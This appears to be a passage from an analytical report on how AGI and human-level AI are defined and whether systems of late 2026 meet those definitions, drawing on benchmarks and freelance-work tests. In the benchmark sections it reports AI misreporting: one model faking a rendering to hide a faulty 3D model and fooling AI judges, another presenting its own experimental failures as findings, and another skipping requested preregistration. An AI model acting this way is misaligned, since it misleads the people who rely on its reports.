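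Toner uses almost the same picture and reaches the opposite conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and says the term was useful when all of them were far away. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', so the word now makes listeners think of very different machines. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not human-level in most ways.

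These views are compatible. The comparison with the Alps is a good answer to anyone who thinks a concept without a sharp edge is empty. It also explains why the same word could guide research for twenty years and then start to cause confusion. But people who have to settle a bet or write a law in 2026 need a more precise threshold than the comparison provides. The comparison also does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept that the region exists and still say nothing sudden happens when one enters it.

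### Smaller sets of tasks

Toner suggests instead naming the particular milestone that is supposed to change things and explaining why it would. Fully automated AI research, for instance, could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better ones at an increasing rate. AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips would no longer need people.

Some forecasters already work this way. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a definition by effect, so nobody could be sure that a system met it until the change had happened. He therefore adds a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

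- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages worldwide in 2016.
- It is itself the technology that drives the change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs is an ordinary work-based definition that sets the required share at one half. The condition about scientists also specifies work, but adds an effect that people could confirm only later. The condition about surveillance and weapons does not require a range of work.

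Karnofsky's later term, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), is more clearly a definition by work. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* uses it for one or more AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky hoped to avoid the "baggage" of the AGI debate, since he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world. He chose these tasks because progress currently depends on a limited number of human minds. If AI could do all the work of having new ideas, including ideas for making more AI, each round of ideas could lead to more AI and so to more ideas. One activity that still needed people could hold up this loop, so PASTA requires automating essentially all the activities.

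The automated coder covers an even smaller set of tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, defines it as the full automation of coding.

| Milestone | Task set | Required share |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (the condition about jobs) | Paid work in 2016 | More than half, by jobs or wages |
| PASTA | Activities that advance science and technology | Essentially all |
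| Automated coder | Coding | All |

Even in a small set of tasks, the last one can be hard to automate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that AI gets closer and closer to automating all AI research but never does. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, AI automates all coding once it reaches a certain level of capability. METR uses Amdahl's law to calculate how much the remaining human work matters. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating 90 per cent of the work makes the job 10 times faster, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times faster. The last few per cent can therefore matter more than everything before them, but the formula gives no reason to choose 99 per cent as the threshold.

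People who adopt these milestones accept that no single threshold suits every purpose and that a threshold needs a stated reason, but not that thresholds are useless. They still have to specify which activities count as coding and how good the code has to be, just as someone defining AGI has to specify tasks and a comparator. Majumdar's theorem also applies to these milestones, since a system might be excellent at writing new programs but poor at maintaining old ones.

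Narayanan and Kapoor may need a threshold of this kind themselves. They doubt that AI will be able to improve itself at an ever-increasing rate, but they admit they could be wrong and want systems that would give early warning if it did. They point out that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger. A warning system could track the share of AI research that machines can do without people, which would require a list of research tasks and a way to weight them. Nobody would have to declare that AGI had arrived, but someone would still have to decide how high the share could go before a laboratory had to respond.

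## Which systems count

Tracking the share of AI research that machines do without people requires deciding which systems count. The work might come from one model, from a dozen programs that each do one step, or from a model that needs an engineer's help whenever it gets stuck. Definitions of human-level AI treat these cases differently, and many don't specify which ones count.

### One machine or many, and what "unaided" means

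In most cases, whether a system counts as human-level AI depends on two features of the definition's wording: whether a single system must do all the required work or several machines can share it, and how much help people may give.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used two wordings. They asked new respondents when machines would be "collectively able" to do over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They asked people who had already taken the 2016 survey when "unaided machines" would do every task. The word "collectively" lets separate programs count together, such as one that translates and another that prepares taxes. The older wording lacks that word, but the plural "machines" suggests the same reading, as does a question in *When Will AI Exceed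 Human Performance?* about when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work.

*A Definition of AGI* describes a single machine, "an AI" that matches a well-educated adult, whereas the surveys compare machines in general with workers in general.

The surveys don't define "unaided". The sensible reading is that people must not do part of the task itself. A system can still use software tools, since those are machines too, and it can rely on people to make its chips and run the power stations, just as human workers rely on farmers for food. A customer also has to explain what they want, so a fair rule is to allow the help that a human worker would get on the same task. A new accountant gets instructions and can ask the occasional question, but doesn't have a colleague who corrects every entry.

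People can help a system before its task begins. Kriuk points out that people adapt a general model to a new task by choosing its instructions, training it further or selecting documents for it to consult, so they are still involved, but at an earlier stage. An engineer who spends a week preparing a model for each new job is helping it, even if it then runs alone. But human recruits need training too, so the fair comparison is between the hours people spend preparing the model and the hours they spend preparing a recruit.

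### How the definitions treat nine cases

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman but narrow. It would not be human-level under any of the main definitions, because they all require a wide range of tasks. AI Impacts gives the example of a microscope, which may be worth more to a company than an extra employee but has none of the traits that people care about in human-level AI.

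A large enough set of narrow programs is a harder case. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence could take the form of "Comprehensive AI Services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that does a particular task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns a translation and then stops. Some services would coordinate others to do more complex work.

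If such services covered nearly all work, the MTAIR project would count them as HLMI, because its definition lets machines qualify collectively. The HLMI surveys probably would too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey that sets its threshold at half of all economically useful work, explicitly includes Drexler's model. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" that outperform humans at most valuable work, which could mean that each system does so alone or that they do so together.

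Morris and colleagues rate the generality of a system, but do not specify when several programs count as one system. A developer could put a thousand services behind one chat window and have a program pass each request to the right one. An evaluator would see a single system that could do almost anything. Morris and colleagues judge capabilities, not processes, so they would have little reason to object to how the system was built, although they would still require it to learn new skills. The same arrangement might satisfy *A Definition of AGI*, but services designed for jobs would not necessarily pass its tests, such as recalling a story two days later.

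Running more copies of one model adds more speed than breadth. If one copy cannot read an X-ray, a thousand copies cannot either. Copies can add some accuracy by voting. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven copies will be right about 92 per cent of the time. In practice, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. More copies also cost more. If a person costs $40 an hour and a copy costs $2, then 20 copies that together take an hour to do the person's hour of work also cost $40, and so fail the surveys' requirement that machines be cheaper. Definitions that compare an AI with individual people leave open whether copies may take a test together.

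A system that hires people to do the difficult parts is not "unaided". Morris and colleagues do not count Amazon Mechanical Turk as AI, since people do its tasks, but they do require a general system to know when to ask for help. A system should therefore get credit for asking a customer which of two accounts to close, but not for reading the customer's handwriting if it pays somebody else to read it. Hiring can also be the task itself, as when a site manager hires bricklayers, and a machine that does the manager's job should get credit for hiring them. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter seems to exclude heavy reliance on people, but the charter sets no limit.

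Another case is a method that could produce a competent program for any job within a month, but that its developers have used for only three. AI Impacts says a definition should settle whether a machine must exist. The survey question about occupations counts this method because it covers what people could build. The MTAIR definition counts machines that learn quickly by human standards, and a month is quick compared with the years it takes to train a nurse. The charter's wording seems to require systems that already outperform people. Morris and colleagues don't require deployment, but the developers would still have to demonstrate a system that could do the other jobs.

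Sandberg (2014) describes whole brain emulation as scanning a brain, decoding its circuits and running a simulation that matches it function for function. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as one of three routes to human-level AI, alongside building AI from scratch and basing it loosely on the brain. None of the five definitions rules out emulation, but even a perfect emulation of one ordinary person would fail most of them. Several require the skills of an entire workforce, and an emulated history teacher could teach history but couldn't audit a bank or design a bridge. Few educated adults would get full marks on the tests in *A Definition of AGI*. Emulations of many well-chosen workers could meet a collective definition if they were cheap enough to run.

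A system without a body can qualify under the definitions from the MTAIR project, Morris and colleagues, and *A Definition of AGI*, because they leave out physical tasks. It doesn't meet the definition in the HLMI surveys unless it can operate robots, because "every task" includes mending roofs. OpenAI's charter doesn't limit "work" to mental work, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can drop a research programme without changing its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues also accept that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, but this would be a fact about how to build AGI, not an extra requirement for counting as AGI.

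None of the five definitions mentions a person with a brain implant. Their wording seems to exclude a person and an implant working together, because the person does part of the work. If the implant appeared to do nearly all the thinking, an evaluator could test it without the person, and if it still did the work, the implant alone would be the AI. Implants could also raise the standard of human performance that an AI has to match, as AI tools can.

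In the table, "yes" means a system of this kind can qualify if it does the work well enough, and "open" means the wording allows either answer.

| Case | HLMI surveys | Risk modelling (MTAIR) | OpenAI's charter | DeepMind's levels | Hendrycks's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superhuman narrow program | No | No | No | No | No |
| Narrow programs that together cover all work | Probably | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
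| General model with tools and a harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since testers switch off search |
| Thousands of copies | Yes, if cheaper than people | Yes | Probably | Open | Open |
| System that hires people for parts of the task | No | Probably not | Probably not | No credit for their work | Probably not |
| Method not yet trained for most jobs | Open | Yes, if it learns quickly | Probably not | No | No |
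| Emulated brain | Yes, if cheaper than people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mind without a body | Only if it can operate robots | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a brain implant | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

### Whether a collection can be general

Most of the "open" entries concern collections of machines. People who would exclude collections argue that many narrow skills do not add up to general ability. Suppose a chess player wins prize money in Portugal and gets into a dispute about the tax. A chess program, a translator and a tax program might each be excellent but unable to handle the case together, because nobody built a part that connects them. A person with moderate knowledge of all three subjects could make a start. Kriuk distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without a person redesigning the system. A collection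 might cover every job on the day of the test but be unable to adapt at all.

A related objection is that people can retrain when a new kind of work appears, but a fixed collection of parts can't do that work until engineers build a part for it.

Counting machines together can also give one of them credit for another's work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) discusses a proof that OpenAI proposed for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then translated it into a formal language and verified it. If the proof holds up, it is evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do together, but AGI Society warns that it does not show that Astra can both produce and verify such a proof.

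One reason to count collections of programs is that ten employees replaced by ten programs lose their jobs just as surely as if one program had replaced them all. Another is that no single person can do every job, so it seems fairer to compare one machine with one person and many machines with many people.

Drexler also answers the objection about engineers by arguing that the services can include one that develops new services. He lists the steps involved, such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, building and testing a system, monitoring it in use and improving it. If a port needed a program to spot damaged shipping containers, the development service would ask what kinds of damage matter, gather pictures, train a program and test it. The finished program could only spot damage to containers, but the collection of services would have gained a skill without an engineer's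 help.

Such a collection is general in the sense that matters for work. The ability to learn lies in the development service rather than in each program, which Drexler considers an advantage because a translation program doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it. But he was describing a future possibility, and in 2019 he expected fundamental innovations, including new ways of defining tasks, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". A collection that still needed people for these innovations would not be working unaided on a really new kind of job.

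The objections therefore apply to a fixed collection of systems but not to one that can extend itself. A definition can distinguish the two by including unfamiliar jobs and barring engineers from helping, much as it would to test whether a single model can learn. It then doesn't need to require a single system.

Recording which kind of system qualified is still useful for safety. LessWrong contrasts services with an agent that pursues open-ended goals without a time limit. Services could do most of the world's work even if none of them had such goals, and the MTAIR project considers "distributed, non-agentic" intelligence as a separate possibility. Drexler does not think this makes services safe, since people could use them to build dangerous agents. A regulator worried about a machine's goals should ask about them directly, because knowing whether one system or many did the work is not enough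 to determine them.

### The model or the whole system

A similar question arises for a single model, because a harness can do part of the work, as it did when GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

One argument for judging the model alone is that a harness can contain a solution to the task that its engineers worked out. A harness for insurance claims might follow a fixed script of 40 steps and use the model only to summarise a letter. Most of the skill would then belong to whoever wrote the script. Differences between harnesses also make it hard to compare models. *Defining AI Agents* describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reduces this problem by using a common harness for nine benchmarks.

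*A Definition of AGI* tests systems with search switched off because tools can hide a missing ability, but it accepts that a memory system could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it learns. It therefore allows added parts unless they hide a weakness without removing it.

On the other hand, a model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. It needs a harness even to send an email, and a customer who pays for work gets what the model and harness produce together. A harness can also let a system adapt in ways the model cannot. Kriuk complains that a large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree, a series of simple branching questions, would solve the problem better. But if the harness lets the model run code, it can write and use a decision tree, which adds the tree to the system without changing the model's own structure.

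People rely on notes and tools too, and nobody judges an accountant without their spreadsheets and files. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that people working together with software and online archives already form superhuman intelligences. If the people in the comparison may use tools, it seems unfair to deny them to the machine. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than one without them.

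The analogy is weaker when engineers write the notes. An accountant decides what to write down and when to open a spreadsheet, but engineers may build those decisions into a model's harness. Anthropic's definition of an agent, which *Defining AI Agents* quotes, requires the model to direct its own processes and use of tools. This suggests that it is reasonable to credit the model when it chooses what to search for and record, because the harness then resembles a worker's desk, whereas a harness that scripts those choices is closer to a supervisor's instructions.

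A definition by work is better applied to the model with its harness, as long as one general-purpose harness is used for all the tasks. A developer who writes a separate harness for each of 900 occupations has in effect built 900 systems from one model. These should be judged separately under a definition that requires a single system. Under a collective definition they can be counted together, but the developer's work should count as human help if each new occupation needs another harness.

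## Whether the systems of late 2026 qualify

By late November 2026, the leading systems included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Each can use a computer through a harness, so testers can give it the same work they would give an office employee. But judging real work takes people a long time, and some of the best evidence still comes from tests of slightly older models.

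### Documents compared side by side

OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, in September 2025. Experienced professionals compare a document produced by a model with one produced by another professional. The tasks included replying to an unhappy customer and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 49 per cent of the comparisons and GPT-5 40.6 per cent. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 47.6 and 38.8 per cent.

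Two equally good professionals would each win half of such comparisons if there were no ties, so Claude was already close to the experts a year ago, but only at producing a document from a clear request. OpenAI acknowledged that this is a small part of any professional's job, and thought that Claude's attractive graphics had swayed some of the judges.

A newer version, GDPval v2, uses longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points more on it than GPT-6 Astra. That figure is OpenAI's own, and a gain between two models doesn't show whether either matches a person. The company Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, on which GPT-6 Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier position, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.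 This is a reason not to rely on the developer's figures alone, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was worse at office work, because a model can drop in a ranking when its rivals improve.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on the July 2026 results. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

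The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators had finished only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent.

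Some of the improvement came from the harness, which now included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. This makes the comparison between models uneven, but it doesn't weaken the result as evidence of what a whole system can do.

The human evaluators are the main strength of the index. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was faulty. An evaluator could discover the fault only by opening the model in the right software. When the organisers tried AI judges instead, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

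The projects include a lot of visual design and no nursing, teaching or management, so they are not a fair sample of the economy. Fable 5.2 would presumably do better than Fable 5. But "most" work means more than half, so even on these projects, a newer system would need to more than triple the July score to qualify.

### Full credit and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model can operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score counts only finished tasks, an employer could leave nearly three-quarters of them to Astra. If it includes partial credit, Astra finished fewer, and we can't tell how many from the score alone. For example, a system that met seven of ten requirements on every task would score 70 per cent with partial credit and zero without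 it.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and running a pilot experiment. The testers marked each result against what they would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

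A competent employee would notice many of the faults. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. This is the most direct evidence about the newest systems, but it covers a few kinds of work at one small organisation. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. If testers keep dropping tasks that models can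 do, the models will always appear to fail at everything.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, also has a partial-credit measure. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this measure, but the comparison covered all 122 tasks for Astra and only 113 for Fable. AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, is a better guide to Astra's reliability. According to OpenAI, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt would do about as well, since 0.91^5 is roughly 0.62, so a single-attempt score would give a much more favourable impression.

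### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

- *p* is the model's chance of success.
- *t* is how long the task takes a person.
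- *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *H*.
- *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon at about four hours. Those two figures fit the formula with *b* equal to 1, which gives a horizon of an hour and 47 minutes at 90 per cent and just under ten minutes at 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure extrapolates well beyond the two reported figures, but it shows why "can do 16-hour tasks" means little to an employer without the success rate.

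The measurements are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence, and Newsroom America summarises it in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring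 philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to program by rewarding code that passes automatic checks, but they have no such check for whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

### Time horizons inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Google have both published results for the work that their staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the type of work, with agents completing 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

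These horizons are much shorter than METR's. Naam calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure is based on data published with Gemini 4 Argon, and the OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend to current models are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks are badly misleading as a guide to real work.

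Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, whereas an expert who knows the particular project might finish up to ten times faster. The same task could then count as five hours on METR's chart and half an hour inside OpenAI. Even a full tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three to four times. Some of that may be because employees give AI the messy tasks that benchmark designers avoid. Naam therefore seems right that real work is harder, though the size of the difference depends on which baseline is used.

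### Whether the machine is cheaper

The definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth an average of $600, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each. But a client who didn't know which projects would succeed would have to pay for the failures too. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time and 16.1% of its projects were acceptable, each acceptable project would cost about $930 ($150/0.161). The actual cost would be lower if Fable 5 often stopped early, and higher if the client had to pay someone to check the work.

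METR also compares costs using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person is better value. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between zero and $3,300 for six models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The human cost is a rough estimate, and this is only one contest, but one task on which people are better value is enough to rule out HLMI.

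Costs are falling quickly. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A limit on cost may therefore exclude systems for a much shorter time than a requirement for good judgement.

### Why success on tasks can exceed success in jobs

Lee points out that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, a task is often connected to others, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. An employee may also have to work out that something needs doing before anyone asks, whereas a benchmark usually gives the model the task.

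One weak ability can also keep AI from doing a whole job. *The Shape of AI*, by Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, calls this a bottleneck. It gives the example of AI that is very good at diagnosing illness from a written description but not good enough at reading medical images to replace a doctor. Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. AI may identify a promising drug in a day, but researchers still have to recruit patients for a clinical trial and wait for the results.

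Studies of finished output suggest that bottlenecks matter a lot. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A gap like this could arise if, for example, coding is 36 per cent of the work in a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent of what it was, which allows 30 per cent more releases. The study did not measure coding's share of the work, however, and extra coding activity isn't the same as faster coding.

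Research has similar bottlenecks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish every step without producing research that an expert would accept.

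AI can still have a large effect without doing anyone's whole job. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

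Even if the finding is right, it is not evidence that Claude can replace a researcher. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work in almost no time and people did the rest. That doubling would be a very serious matter for anyone worried about rapid AI progress, but under OpenAI's charter it also matters that people would still do half of the work.

### The claims of September 2026

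When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age reports that he particularly emphasized the model's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, adds that he thought everyone defined AGI differently. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

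Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further and announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Altman's and Brockman's views are hard to reconcile as one company's message, but the two men could still agree about everything Astra can do.

Business Standard compares Astra with the two requirements in OpenAI's charter, autonomy and outperforming people at most valuable work. It finds more progress on autonomy, because Astra can complete many computer tasks once given a goal. On AutomationBench, which tests business processes with several steps, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. It is hard to describe that as outperforming people at most valuable work, which also includes manual jobs.

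Gary Marcus replied that declaring AGI without saying what it means confuses the debate. According to Expansión, he accepted that Astra had made important progress in some areas, such as programming, but thought it still fell short of the usual definitions. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, but such failures matter only under some definitions. A definition by work should ignore them unless the same weakness affects a job, since an accountant can do the job without being able to fold a paper aeroplane.

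Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. He was describing the model's limits, but a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would easily be human-level by most standards. Epoch's evidence suggests that Astra can't yet do that without someone to correct it.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that human-level intelligence is already here. This is easiest to defend if models are compared with one ordinary person on intellectual questions, since the best models contain more knowledge of law, medicine and mathematics than any one person has. It is much harder to defend if they are compared with a professional at that professional's job.

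### Ten tasks and a longer list of tests

In answering Huang, Marcus referred to a ten-task test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised for a bet about the end of 2027. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Others require professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three require exceptional achievements, namely a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight tasks as strong evidence that a system deserves the "general" in AGI.

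Almost every human would fail this test, because anyone who did all seven of the other tasks would still need one of the exceptional achievements to reach eight. The test therefore suits Marcus and Brundage's bet better than it suits a definition of human-level AI. Some of the tasks also need a panel of judges, and a Nobel Prize committee often waits decades before deciding that a discovery was important.

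AGI Society checked GPT-6 Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which asks a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed aspects of intelligence either. AGI Society concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. This review is a useful answer to Huang, because anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should be able to say which of these tests shows it.

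The published numbers also had problems. Live Science reports that after the launch OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test with slightly different settings to find the highest score. A definition by work should use the model's ordinary performance, because that is what a customer would normally get.

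### "Jagged AGI"

In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes most jobs, where using a computer is only part of the work. He concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

He based this on several large tasks. In one, he asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, though he could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt.

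Next, Mollick asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but Fable put the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. He did not launch the business, partly because he worried that customers would pay and not get what they were promised. The experiment therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

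Fable also rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page for each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors in his checks. But the first version was so dull that he called it a "brutal slog", and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

Finally, Mollick asked Fable for original research. It studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same amount when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was 182 pages long, because Fable had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.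 He had asked Fable to register its methods in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

These are the richest published examples of what a late-2026 system can do, but they are a weak test of Mollick's definition because he chose the tasks, gave the feedback and judged most of the results, and no human expert attempted the same tasks. Still, Mollick, Epoch and METR all found that the models were weak where the work depended on judgement.

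The systems also have real strengths. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such a proof could count heavily under a definition that averages mathematics with everything else, but it would not count under one that requires a system to be able to do an Epoch employee's job.

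### The verdicts

Current systems clearly don't meet the broad definitions that include physical work. The HLMI surveys and Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" both cover manual jobs. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes Anthropic's demonstrations of Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. That is impressive for a model that Anthropic hadn't trained on those tasks, but they are far simpler than mending a roof.

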